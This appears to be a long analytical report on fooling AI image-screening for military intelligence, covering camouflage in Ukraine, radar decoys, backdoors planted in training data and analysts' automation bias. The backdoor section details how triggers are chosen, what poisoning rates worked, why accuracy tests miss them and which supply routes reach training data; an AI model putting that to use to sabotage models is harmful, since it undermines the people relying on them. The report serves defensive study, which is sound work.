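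A fake image can also accompany a real event, so detecting the fake does not settle what happened. In March 2026, the *Tehran Times* published "before" and "after" pictures that supposedly showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar. The German broadcaster DW traced the location to a US naval base in Bahrain and found that the "before" picture was genuine and the "after" picture AI-generated. However, other satellite images showed that an Iranian attack had damaged the base.

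Provenance checks cannot reveal an altered scene, because the file is a true record of it. If a crew lays a printed patch on a truck, the satellite photographs the patch and the supplier signs an accurate image. A second supplier's satellite photographs the same patch. The second image may still help if it shows the truck from an angle at which the pattern fails, but the agency then learns about the truck from the better view, not from the provenance checks, which both files still pass.

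## Tyres, striped paint and radar decoys in the war in Ukraine

Since 2023, Russian forces have used materials much cruder than a computed adversarial patch to alter what cameras and radars record. They have laid tyres on bombers, painted zebra stripes on trucks and put out decoys that look real on radar. Nothing public suggests that anyone designed these measures against a particular model. They are closer to the ordinary concealment that RAND expected an army to prefer. The war has tested them for three years, but neither army publishes the results.

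### Tyres on the bombers at Engels

On 28 August 2023, a satellite photographed a Tu-95 bomber at Russia's Engels-2 air base with tyres spread over its wings and the top of its fuselage. Ukrainian drones had repeatedly attacked the base, about 300 miles (480 kilometres) from Ukraine. According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024), other satellite images showed tyres on Tu-160 bombers, and a photograph of a covered Su-34 strike jet circulated on Telegram.

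Some observers thought the tyres might give a little physical protection against drones. The War Zone, an American military news site, thought it more likely that they were there to confuse missiles. Ukraine had recently begun firing a land-attack version of its Neptune missile, reportedly with an infrared imaging seeker, and had received British and French cruise missiles with similar seekers. Such a seeker compares the scene ahead with stored images of the target. Radio jamming doesn't affect it, so the defender has to shoot the missile down or change the image the seeker captures. Both explanations could be right, since a layer of rubber could absorb some fragments and also break up the aircraft's outline.

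In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" at a public discussion of AI. She said many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane from above when there are tyres on its wings. In the remarks quoted by The War Zone, she was talking about these models and the data used to train them. She didn't mention missile seekers, say what the Russians intended or give any measurements. The remarks therefore don't confirm The War Zone's theory about seekers, although it presented them as official confirmation.

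### Missile seekers and screening models

A missile's seeker has to recognise one aircraft in the last moments of flight, and if it fails, the missile may miss. A model screening images of the same base has no such deadline, and an analyst can open an image whatever the model's output. Analysts had good reason to look at Engels, a well-known bomber base under regular attack. Journalists noticed the tyres in commercial satellite images, so the tyres did not hide the bombers from people.

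Tyres laid on aircraft could still make an automated count wrong. Suppose software counts the bombers at 30 airfields every day, and analysts open an image only when a count changes. If crews covered half the bombers at one base, the count there might fall as if the aircraft had left, and an analyst would open the image and see the tyres. It would be worse for the agency if a bomber landed at a minor airfield and crews covered it with tyres before the next satellite pass. If the model missed it, the count would stay the same and no analyst would open the image.

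No published test measures how much tyres lower a screening model's recall. The Dutch tests on aircraft offer a rough comparison. In those tests, even random noise cut average precision to about half when it covered 4 percent of the box around each aircraft. Tyres along both wings can cover more than that, so Moore's statement is believable for a model that was not trained on images of aircraft with tyres on them. However, tyres form rows of dark rings rather than random noise, and the Dutch tests used an old detector.

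Russia has also painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels and the outline of a submarine, with a false sail (the tower on top of the hull), at a naval base. These decoys are probably meant to draw missiles onto empty concrete, but a screening model could also report them as real. An analyst would usually notice that a flat painting casts no shadow, but only after opening the image.

### Zebra stripes on trucks

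Pictures of Russian army trucks with bold white patterns began to appear online in late May 2026. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, one with roughly straight stripes and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both covered most of the truck, including the wheels. The press called the designs dazzle paint, after the patterns that Britain's navy used in the First World War to make a ship's course and speed hard to judge through a periscope.

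The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Ukraine was then sending drones up to 200 kilometres behind the front to destroy supply trucks. One was the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene drone that reportedly costs $6,000. Its software can flag possible targets, the operator picks one, and the drone steers itself into it. The paint could disrupt the first step, in which software searches the road for trucks. A screening model performs the same task on drone video for an intelligence agency, so the case is relevant to screening even though the Russians were trying to avoid being hit.

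A person recognises a striped truck from the arrangement of its cab, cargo bed and wheels, and from the fact that it is driving in a column along a supply road. People also know that anyone can repaint a truck. A detector relies on cues from its training images, which for Russian vehicles would include forest-green paint and the "Z" marking, according to RFE/RL. Stripes cover much of the green and add strong edges where the training images had plain panels. The detector may still find a truck-like object but score it below the threshold.

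Developers of military software also have a reason not to make a model too tolerant of unusual paint. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses, for example, should not treat school buses as military. A model that recognises only a narrow range of appearances is safer for civilians but easier to evade by repainting a vehicle.

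The width of the stripes matters for satellite screening. A truck 2.5 metres wide spans about eight pixels in an image with 30-centimetre pixels. Narrow stripes would blur into grey at that resolution, so the truck might just look pale, whereas a low-flying drone would record every stripe. Wide stripes would be visible in both satellite and drone images.

### The race between repainting and retraining

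Engineers who know about a pattern can add it to the training data. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that this would take thousands of images of painted vehicles, and that the Russians could then change the design and start the cycle again. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note from his Radionavigation Laboratory, calls the underlying weakness "brittleness", a model's dependence on a few very specific features.

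How much a pattern gains depends on two periods. Let R be the days from its first use until an updated model is in service, and L the days until the army changes the pattern. If retraining solves the problem completely, then

share of time the pattern works = R ÷ L, up to a maximum of 1

If the pattern changes every 60 days, the paint works a sixth of the time when retraining takes ten days and all the time when it takes six months. Moore had made this point about the tyres in 2024. She said that if a response takes six months and the adversary puts something else on the wings the next day, the effort has gained very little. She wanted a model's users to be able to label new images themselves and have the model retrained on them.

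Zhang and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radar and the faster side gained the advantage. They estimate that engineers need days to weeks to develop a fix for an attack on an AI system, then hours to deploy it as a software update. Noticing the attack can take much longer, but in this case it was easy because Russian bloggers posted photographs of the trucks.

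The need for thousands of images may also be less of an obstacle because, as Newdick points out, developers can train recognition software quickly in simulation. They could repaint trucks digitally instead of waiting to film real ones, then send one update to every drone, while the Russians have to repaint their trucks one by one. But nobody knows how well a model trained on two patterns would handle a third. A fleet with many designs would be harder to learn than a fleet with one, even if each truck kept its paint for months.

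Newdick also raises the possibility of training drones to detect the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. The paint would then reveal the truck to software as well as to people. But Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, warns against training a model too heavily on one pattern. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a republished France 24 report, she says the model might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or printing on a building.

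A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that the Russians were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting too, but declined to discuss specifics. He added that a human always authorises a strike. RFE/RL suggested that the swirling design might be an early step in this contest. However, Newdick's article of 1 June already shows both designs, so they may simply be the work of different units.

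### What is known about the paint's effect

Nobody has published a comparison of how often software detects striped and plain trucks on the same road, which would settle the matter. The public evidence consists of conflicting opinions. Humphreys thinks the paint may work better than many people realise. A Russian military blogger quoted in Modern Ghana thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms, but said that only combat would show whether it did.

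Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the paint would not stop his units from burning the trucks, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and a commander would probably say this whether or not the paint worked. He could also be right even if the software misses many striped trucks, because an operator who sees one on the screen can attack it without the software's help, and the stripes make it easier for a person to notice. The paint matters most on stretches of road that no person is watching, which Kolesnyk's remark does not cover.

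The type of sensor may matter more than the painted design. Marijan notes that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, which detect engine heat, so a striped truck would look much the same to them as a plain one. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, adds that the stripes' effect depends on how the software combines the two types of image and on whether the paint changes the truck's heat signature. The stripes are therefore most likely to work against a cheap drone with only a daylight camera, or against satellite screening that uses only optical images.

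### What a radar satellite records

Paint does almost nothing against synthetic aperture radar. A SAR satellite sends out pulses of radio waves to one side of its path and records the echoes. A single echo gives very little detail along the direction of flight, because the beam spreads out on its way to the ground:

beam width on the ground ≈ wavelength × distance ÷ antenna length

A 3-metre antenna using a wavelength of 3 centimetres produces a beam about 6 kilometres wide at a distance of 600 kilometres. But the satellite sends many pulses as it moves, and each object's echo changes predictably. By combining the echoes, a computer gets the detail that a single antenna kilometres long would provide, and this imaginary antenna is called the "synthetic aperture".

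The brightness of each spot in the image depends on how much energy came back to the satellite. Calm water reflects the pulse away and looks dark. A corner reflector, made of three flat metal plates that meet at right angles, bounces the pulse from one plate to the next and back the way it came. Zhang and colleagues note that a reflector only a foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, so it appears far larger to the radar than it is. Reflectors therefore avoid the problem that made RAND's printed patches useless from high up.

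A decoy that fools a camera can fail against radar because the echo depends on an object's material, shape and contents. A plain inflatable tank has the right outline but lacks the metal plates, corners and cavities that give a real tank its pattern of bright points. Fabric concealment can fail for similar reasons. *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys*, by the Finnish radar satellite company ICEYE, includes one of the company's images in which a submarine, probably the Rostov-on-Don, is visible under a tarpaulin in occupied Sevastopol. To imitate equipment in a SAR image, a decoy needs metal or a reflective coating that reproduces the main echoes.

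### RAND's test of reflectors as concealment

The RAND team that studied printed patches also tested whether a reflector could hide a vehicle from a SAR detector. It trained a detector to locate and classify vehicles, using public radar images of ten types of military vehicle already pasted into larger radar scenes. The team then added the simulated echo of a foot-wide reflector to the images.

| Condition | Mean average precision |
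|---|---|
| No reflector | 57% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector on each vehicle | 32% |
| A reflector on each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

A reflector on the vehicle cut the detector's precision by more than two-fifths, and retraining restored almost all of it. As with Van Etten's F1 scores, part of the fall may come from vehicles that the detector mislabelled but would still have shown to an analyst. The test was entirely simulated, and Zhang and colleagues did not try images of different resolution or larger reflectors, which they expect could hide a vehicle completely.

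Zhang and colleagues call reflectors a poor way to hide something. A model can be retrained to counter them, and a reflector makes a bright spot that simple software can find without AI. An agency that sees one may send a person or an optical satellite to check. An adversary could instead use a transmitter to add noise or false objects to the radar image. That requires precise tracking of the satellite, but it could deceive analysts as well as software, so an adversary would have little reason to target only software. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that, apart from attacks on the image file, AI adds no new practical weakness to synthetic aperture radar (SAR).

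That conclusion applies only to hiding, because the RAND team left decoys for later work. If a reflector's bright spot makes an agency assign a second satellite or a human reviewer, it has failed to hide a launcher, but a decoy's owner wants that attention. Retraining is also harder with decoys. The detector in RAND's test had to learn to recognise a vehicle despite one added bright spot, whereas a detector facing good decoys has to distinguish two objects that someone has deliberately made alike.

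### Radar decoys in 2026

Ukraine relies heavily on SAR. ArcticToday's *How ICEYE moved from mapping the Arctic to war surveillance* cites reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency had taken more than 4,700 radar images of enemy positions and used about 38 percent of them to prepare attacks. UNITED24 Media's *How a Crowdfunded Ukrainian Satellite Became a Nightmare for Russia’s War Machine* gives a later count of over 5,900 images since 2022. In January 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry signed an agreement for expanded access to ICEYE's images (ICEYE, 2026).

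In September 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence was seeing more false alarms in its SAR images of high-value targets and attributed them to a new generation of Russian decoys, according to Intelligence Online's *Le renseignement militaire ukrainien sollicite Iceye face aux nouveaux leurres radar russes* (2026). The agency turned to ICEYE to discuss how the company's satellites take images and how to adapt. The French publication also reports that the Russian manufacturer Rusbal now makes inflatable decoys with a treated skin that gives a credible radar signature.

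This account comes from one publication and does not establish whether software, analysts or both mistook the decoys for real equipment. It is the closest public example of decoys causing trouble for an intelligence agency's imagery work in this war. The winter timing also matters, because cloud and long nights leave fewer chances to check a suspicious radar image against an optical one.

ICEYE had worked on the same problem with Denmark's armed forces in June. They tested several methods of concealment and deception against its satellites, including metal decoys designed to return the same radar echoes as real equipment. The company says telling decoys from real equipment takes good image quality, repeated images from different angles and recognition software that can detect fine differences. The advice about angles makes sense, because a real launcher's echoes change in a complicated way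 as the satellite moves, and a decoy that matches them from one direction may not match from another. But ICEYE sells both the images and the software, and it published no figures for how many decoys it detected. The Danish forces also used the results to improve their own concealment.

### How false alarms become missed launchers

Decoys can make an agency miss real equipment even if its screening model flags every piece. Suppose analysts have time to check 50 detections a day. On an ordinary day the model produces 50, of which ten are real launchers and 40 are false alarms. The analysts check them all and find the ten launchers. The adversary then puts out 200 convincing decoys, so the ten launchers are now among 250 detections. If the analysts pick 50 at random, they will on average find

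10 × 50 ÷ 250 = 2 launchers

On about one day in ten, analysts will find none of the ten launchers. The model's recall is still 100 percent because it flagged all ten, but the share that analysts find has fallen to 20 percent. An agency that monitors only the model's recall would not detect this drop.

The example assumes that a decoy takes no longer to check than any other detection, but a convincing one probably does. If each decoy takes three times as long, the average check takes 2.6 times as long as before. The analysts then check about 19 detections a day and find fewer than one launcher.

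Analysts would rarely choose at random and would normally start with the highest confidence scores. If every decoy scores below every launcher, they still find all ten launchers. But the decoys may score higher if they stand in the open and resemble the training images while the real launchers are under nets. The top 50 could then all be decoys, and the analysts would do worse than by picking at random.

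Édouard Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that develops decoys, makes a similar argument. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) writes that a successful decoy creates a false picture, and that even a decoy that fails uses up analysts' attention before they reject it. He calls both effects hypotheses. He also expects a system to recognise a fake signature once it has trained on confirmed examples, so a new decoy may do most of its damage when it first appears. The evidence on the economics of decoys is firmer in air defence. Maurin cites reports that about half the drones in Russian swarms were unarmed decoys costing less than $10,000 each, many with a lens that makes them look like armed drones on radar. A Western interceptor missile costs at least several hundred thousand dollars.

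Decoys on the ground are easier to expose than those in the air because they stay in place between satellite passes. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would be worthless against advanced algorithms unless it also mimicked a real aircraft's signature and pattern of life. A launcher that never moves, refuels or receives visitors will eventually look suspicious. Analysts can also record each decoy they identify and exclude it from later searches. At 50 checks a day, 200 decoys would take at least four days to clear, and would then take little of the analysts' time until somebody moved them. The adversary could also replace a recorded decoy with a real launcher, so analysts would have to recheck the recorded positions from time to time.

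## Hidden triggers planted in training data

Each time engineers retrain a screening model to recognise new paint or decoys, an adversary has a chance to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Many researchers call a backdoored model a trojan.

### A trigger chosen before training

An adversary planting a backdoor chooses a trigger, adds it to some training images and gives those images false labels, whereas someone designing an adversarial patch has to find a weakness in a finished model. To hide trucks from a detector, for example, the adversary would supply pictures in which ordinary trucks are labeled but trucks with the trigger are not. Because the model is trained to match these labels, it learns to treat the trigger as a sign that there is nothing to report.

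The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) notes that an attacker can choose any pattern for a backdoor, whereas an attack on a finished model needs a calculated one. The trigger can therefore be plain and large, which avoids the loss of fine detail that probably helped defeat RAND's printed patches. The attacker may also need no knowledge of the model. *CBV* (2026), which attacks vision-language models, assumes an attacker who only publishes a poisoned dataset and waits for others to train on it. However, only models trained on the poisoned data contain the backdoor, so the attacker has to get that data to the right agency.

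### Why an accuracy test misses it

Suppose an agency tests two models, one sound and one backdoored, on pictures of 1,000 trucks, none of which carries the trigger. Each model flags 900 trucks, so both have a recall of 90 percent. If the testers added the trigger to every truck, the sound model might still flag 880 while the backdoored one flagged 50. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a test with the trigger added, but its researchers had planted the trigger themselves, whereas an agency doesn't know what trigger to add.

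A few stray triggers in the test set would not help much. Let q be the share of test trucks that carry the trigger, r the recall on ordinary trucks and t the recall on trucks with the trigger:

measured recall = (1 − q) × r + q × t

If two trucks in 1,000 carry the trigger, the backdoored model scores 0.998 × 0.90 + 0.002 × 0.05 = 89.8 percent, a drop of 0.2 points that nobody would investigate.

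The test is even less useful if the agency takes its test images from the same poisoned collection. The test set then contains false labels too, so when the model ignores a truck with the trigger, that counts as a correct answer. The thesis *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) explains that a backdoored model makes few errors on either the corrupted training data or clean new data, so neither error rate reveals the backdoor.

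### Early experiments on overhead imagery

*Deep Learning from Space* (Brewer, 2022) reports the first tests of backdoors in models trained on satellite images. Brewer and his colleagues used two image collections, one of land types and one of roads graded by quality, with a visible square as the trigger. The attack's success ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending largely on the image's true class and the class the attacker wanted the model to assign. An adversary who could not test the finished model would have trouble predicting how well the attack would work.

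In *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) repeated this attack on other models and compared it with a subtler one of their own, which blends a faint second picture into the whole image. For each attack, they altered 30 percent of the training images and counted a success whenever a model mislabelled a test image containing the trigger. The ranges below cover four models.

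| Trigger and image collection | Attack success | Loss of accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Visible square, UC Merced (1,050 training images) | 45–86% | 4–14 points |
| Visible square, AID (5,000 training images) | 94–99.6% | 0–2 points |
| Faint blend, UC Merced | 67–85% | 4–7 points |
| Faint blend, AID | 93–96% | 0–3 points |

On the larger collection, both attacks nearly always worked and barely changed ordinary accuracy. On the smaller one, the square lowered accuracy by 12 points or more in three of the four models, which a careful buyer might notice. The success figures also include mistakes a model would have made anyway. One older method tested was counted as succeeding on 21 percent of UC Merced images, but the same model mislabelled 17 percent of the clean ones.

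The faint blend covers the entire picture, so nobody could paint it on the ground. An adversary using it would have to corrupt the training data and later alter the image file. The square is more practical, but at UC Merced's resolution it would measure about 7.5 metres on each side, much wider than a truck.

An adversary who supplied 30 percent of an agency's training data would also be one of its main sources. Altering more images can expose the attack, too, by lowering accuracy on clean images. When Dräger and colleagues used a very faint trigger, accuracy on clean UC Merced images fell from about 92 percent with a tenth of the training images altered to about 63 percent with four-tenths altered. But Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, cite successful attacks that altered only 1 percent of the training data, and others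 that altered as little as 0.005 percent, which would be 50 images in a million. The 1 percent figure comes from recommendation software, and it is unclear how far either figure applies to overhead detectors.

These experiments are now mostly outdated. They used models designed between 2012 and 2020 that label a whole picture, whereas a screening model has to find small objects in it. *Stealth Backdoor Attack for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes triggers that blend into the background terrain, but the models it attacks also label whole pictures.

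### Backdoors that make objects disappear

Researchers were slower to study backdoors in detectors. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes attacks that "cloak" objects so that a detector misses them, and others that cause false alarms.

*BadDet+* (2026) argues that earlier attacks on detectors had limited practical effect. It proposes a single method for making objects vanish or get the wrong label, and reports that the method holds up better under realistic training and test conditions. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), a single backdoor can also make a detector lose objects, mislabel them and invent new ones across an entire image. Such a chaotic result would probably prompt an analyst to check the image, so an attacker hiding one launcher would do better to make only that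 object vanish, which leaves nothing odd on the screen.

### What an adversary can do by display alone

An adversary may be able to influence training without breaking into any system, because agencies retrain their models on new images of the adversary's own territory. Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery*, using satellite images of Shanghai and a model that classified images by whether they contained a building. They pasted patterns only into training images without buildings, so every label stayed true. They hoped the model would learn that the pattern meant "no building", then put patterns on buildings in the test images.

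The attack barely worked. The team ran eight tests, using two kinds of pattern and altering between 1 and 30 percent of the training images. In seven tests, accuracy on images with the pattern stayed between 96 and 101 percent of its normal level. In the eighth it fell to 89 percent, but chance may explain that drop, because only 1 percent of the training images were altered and altering more did less damage. Accuracy on clean images fell to between 95 and 98 percent of normal, so the pattern itself usually added little or nothing to the harm.

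Lanier and colleagues suggest three reasons why the model did not learn the association. The model may not have been accurate enough, or the pattern may have varied too much from one image to the next. The third reason, which seems the most important for retraining, is that the images with the pattern contained no buildings anyway, so the model could get the right answer without using the pattern. If the labels had been false, the model would have had to use the pattern to match them, but an adversary who controls only the scene cannot write the labels.

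Human labelling is therefore a safeguard. If an analyst sees a truck with an odd marking and labels it a truck, the next model learns to recognise what the adversary wanted it to miss. An agency could weaken this protection by letting its current model label new images to save time. Any truck that the model missed would then enter the next training set as empty ground. Haste is also a risk. When the Americans retrained Maven's models overnight in 2022, they can't have had long to check the labels.

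### Other ways into the training data

Public datasets are the easiest for an attacker to reach. Large collections often consist of files spread over many websites. Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy a site's address after it expires and serve altered images to anyone who still downloads the collection. Few of those images would show missile launchers, but they could still affect screening models, many of which start from a general model trained on public photographs. *BadNets*, the 2017 paper that introduced backdoors in image classifiers, showed that the hidden behaviour survived retraining for a new task.

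A company that labels images for an agency has less reach but more control. Its staff can leave trucks with a certain feature unlabelled, and each omission looks like ordinary carelessness. They do not need to alter the images, because an existing feature can serve as the trigger, such as the red car in an example from Reese and colleagues. The adversary would still have to place or recruit an employee there, and a second person labelling the same images might notice the pattern of omissions.

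A supplier that delivers a finished model controls the data, labels and training code, and few buyers can inspect all of these. An intruder may also reach the model while a cloud provider hosts it. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found flaws in two such services, SAP and Hugging Face, that gave them access to customers' private models. If NGA's accreditation of outside models tested only their accuracy, a backdoored model would pass.

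Of these routes, labelling contractors and model suppliers look the most dangerous for a classified screening model, because both could let an adversary put false labels on the right kind of image. The adversary must also keep the trigger hidden until the agency is using the model. If the agency replaces the model before then, the work may be wasted.

Outsiders can't tell how exposed the agencies are. geoLab's *Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP)*, the William & Mary research programme to which Brewer belonged, states that relatively little is known about how susceptible models used for national security are to such attacks.

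### What TrojAI learned about finding backdoors

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find out whether someone who receives a finished model without its training data can tell if it contains a backdoor. The programme's testers built collections of clean and backdoored models, kept some of the collections secret, and had research teams submit software to distinguish the two kinds of model.

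One approach is weight analysis, in which testers look for statistical oddities in a model's internal values without showing it any images. It is fast and works best on small models when testers can compare them with similar models known to be sound or backdoored. In very large models, the traces become too faint to detect.

The other approach, trigger inversion, generally did better, especially as models grew. It resembles the search for an adversarial patch, except that the defender runs it. A program looks for a pattern that pushes the model towards the same wrong answer on many images. If an unusually small or simple pattern does this, the model may have a backdoor. The search takes a lot of computing power and can miss triggers of a kind the program does not consider, such as a change in the colour of the whole picture.

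Models that no one has tampered with can also have weaknesses that resemble planted triggers. A model that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and trigger inversion can lead analysts to mistake such a shortcut for sabotage. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans and report that false positives remained a problem. An adversary who discovers a natural weakness can exploit it too, so whether a weakness was planted matters more to an agency's decision about trusting the supplier than to its decision about using the model.

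*Detecting trojans in satellite imagery AI applications* (Vaidyanathan and Danet, 2022) presents a detector for backdoored models that classify land use. The detector reached 89 percent accuracy without assuming anything about the trigger's size or pattern. At that rate, an agency checking 40 models would misjudge four or five. Engineers could re-examine a few wrongly suspected models, but a backdoored model that passed could screen images for months. Brewer found existing defences generally ineffective on satellite data.

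*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* explains that defences built for classifiers are hard to adapt to detectors because they assume one label per image, whereas a detector produces many. ODSCAN, which adapts trigger inversion to detectors, fails unless the attack turns one particular class into another. Another method works only on detectors that process an image in two stages, so it cannot be used on the YOLO family.

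An adversary might also try to escape notice with a backdoor that works only some of the time. TrojAI's testers examined this in language models. In one round, most detectors did almost as well on these weaker backdoors as on strong ones. In a later round with larger models, four detectors that had been perfect on strong backdoors gave very uneven results on 12 models with weaker ones, and the worst result was close to guessing. But an unreliable backdoor is not much use for hiding something that stays in place. If it works on a share a of satellite passes, and each pass is independent, then

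chance of staying hidden for n passes = aⁿ

A backdoor that works 95 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of hiding a launcher from the model on ten passes in a row. At 50 percent, the chance is about one in a thousand. Hiding a launcher for weeks therefore requires a strong backdoor, and detectors in the later round found strong backdoors most easily.

Engineers who find a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Retraining the model, pruning parts of it or using it to train a new one often weakens the backdoor, but Reese and colleagues regard complete removal without harm to normal performance as unsolved. The safer course is therefore to train a new model from scratch on data that the agency trusts, if it has enough.

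TrojAI's researchers also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. The final report, dated January 2026, states that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". This is some reassurance about public models, though the detectors could have missed well-made backdoors. It is weak evidence about screening models, because agencies do not post them in public repositories. An adversary who had planted a backdoor in a screening model would also have strong reason to save the trigger for a crisis.

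## What analysts miss when the software flags nothing

A printed patch, a new coat of paint or a backdoor can keep the software from flagging a launcher. The launcher then stays hidden unless somebody notices it by eye. Analysts still do much of their scanning manually, so they may open the image tile anyway. How much this helps depends on whether analysts who know the software flagged nothing look as carefully as those working without it.

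Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. Aviation researchers described it first, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. It can lead a person to act on a false alarm, or to overlook something because no alarm came. An adversary who hides equipment from a screening model benefits from the second error.

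### A nuclear device beside a tank

*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) tested whether a cue pointing to one object makes people overlook another. The 16 participants, eight of them Army personnel, sat in a room with hilly terrain projected on the walls and searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow in their view pointed towards every tank and half the mines, but never towards a soldier.

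On one trial in ten, a nuclear device also appeared close to a tank or a soldier. It had no arrow, but it stood out more than the other targets, and participants had instructions to report it ahead of anything else. They missed it 28 percent of the time when it was near a soldier, which had no arrow, and 47 percent of the time when it was near a tank, which had one. They almost never missed the ordinary targets, and the arrows made the mines much quicker to find.

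The experiment's design may exaggerate the effect. Each trial ended when the participant reported one object, so anyone who followed the arrow to the tank and reported it could not keep looking. Every tank also had an arrow and no soldier did, so the tanks themselves may have drawn some of the attention attributed to the arrows. An analyst can keep searching a tile after confirming a flagged truck, but one with a long queue has a reason to move on and could miss a camouflaged launcher in the same tile.

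### Cue boxes on radar images

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), reports a US Air Force experiment that came closer to an imagery analyst's work. Twelve observers viewed SAR images of a Scud missile launcher parked near two other vehicles and were asked to click on the launcher. Each observer saw 180 images with four boxes from target-finding software and the same 180 without boxes. None had used radar operationally, though nine had taken part in earlier studies with SAR images.

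On average, observers located the launcher 79 percent of the time both with and without the boxes, but the effect of the boxes varied widely depending on what they covered.

| Vehicles inside the boxes | Open ground | Edge of a wood | Scattered pines | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| None of the three | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Launcher and one truck | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
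| All three | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

When all four boxes were false alarms, observers did worse than with no help. This happened only near trees, which produce confusing radar echoes. On open ground, observers found the launcher every time even though every box was in the wrong place, so misleading cues may matter little when an object is obvious.

The overall fall from 79 to 71 percent may overstate the effect of the bad cues. See and colleagues compared performance on the 60 images in which the boxes missed every vehicle with average performance on all 180 images without boxes. If the software missed the vehicles in images that were also harder for people, observers would have done worse on those 60 even without the boxes.

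The boxes also made observers more confident. Among the scattered pines, accuracy was 63 percent without boxes and 62 percent with them, while average confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 on a six-point scale. An agency that asked its analysts whether the software helped them could easily get a misleading answer.

In a 1986 experiment that See and colleagues review, people designated the right radar target 67 percent of the time by hand and 90 percent of the time with software that produced one false alarm per image. With three false alarms per image, their accuracy fell back to 67 percent. Decoys could cancel a screening model's benefit by causing similar false alarms.

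### Cancers without a mark

The radar experiment could not measure how people treat an image with no detections, because every image contained a launcher and every aided image contained boxes. The best evidence on this comes from breast screening, where researchers can find out later which women had cancer. Software marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays), and a person decides whether to call the woman back for further tests.

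Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 British film readers 60 cases, half of them cancers. They chose many cases on which the software had failed, so it had marked only ten of the 30 cancers in the right place. The researchers did not tell the readers this, and the readers did so badly that the team gave the same cases to 19 other readers, who worked without the software. The table shows how often each group made the right decision.

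| Cases | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, with no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

Readers with the software called back 52 percent of the women with cancer, compared with 68 percent for readers without it. The gap was widest for cancers the software had not marked. Experienced readers who reviewed the films judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible. Excluding those six, readers called back 33 percent of the women with unmarked cancers when they had the software and 54 percent when they did not.

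The two groups were made up of different people, and the researchers had not assigned them at random. The group with the software also did nine points worse on cancers that the software had marked correctly, although that difference was not statistically significant. Correct marks are unlikely to have made the group miss those cancers, so it may have been more reluctant to call anyone back, which would also explain why it cleared more healthy women. Subtracting those nine points as a rough correction reduces the gap on visible cancers that the software did not mark from 21 points to 12.

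Later experiments support the main finding. *The message matters* (2024) summarises several in which software helped people find the cancers it marked correctly, but made them more likely to miss the ones it didn't mark than if they had worked without it.

An ordinary trial may not reveal this problem. An earlier clinical trial of the same software found no significant effect on readers' average performance, but only about 16 of its 180 cases were cancers the software had missed. Recall figures for aided analysts on ordinary imagery could likewise show little about how often they would miss manipulated equipment.

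### Why an unmarked image looks safe

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have searched less thoroughly when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and taken the lack of a mark as a second opinion that it was harmless. An analyst could likewise see an odd shape under a net clearly but decide it is a shed because the model did not flag it, an error that extra time or better eyesight would not prevent.

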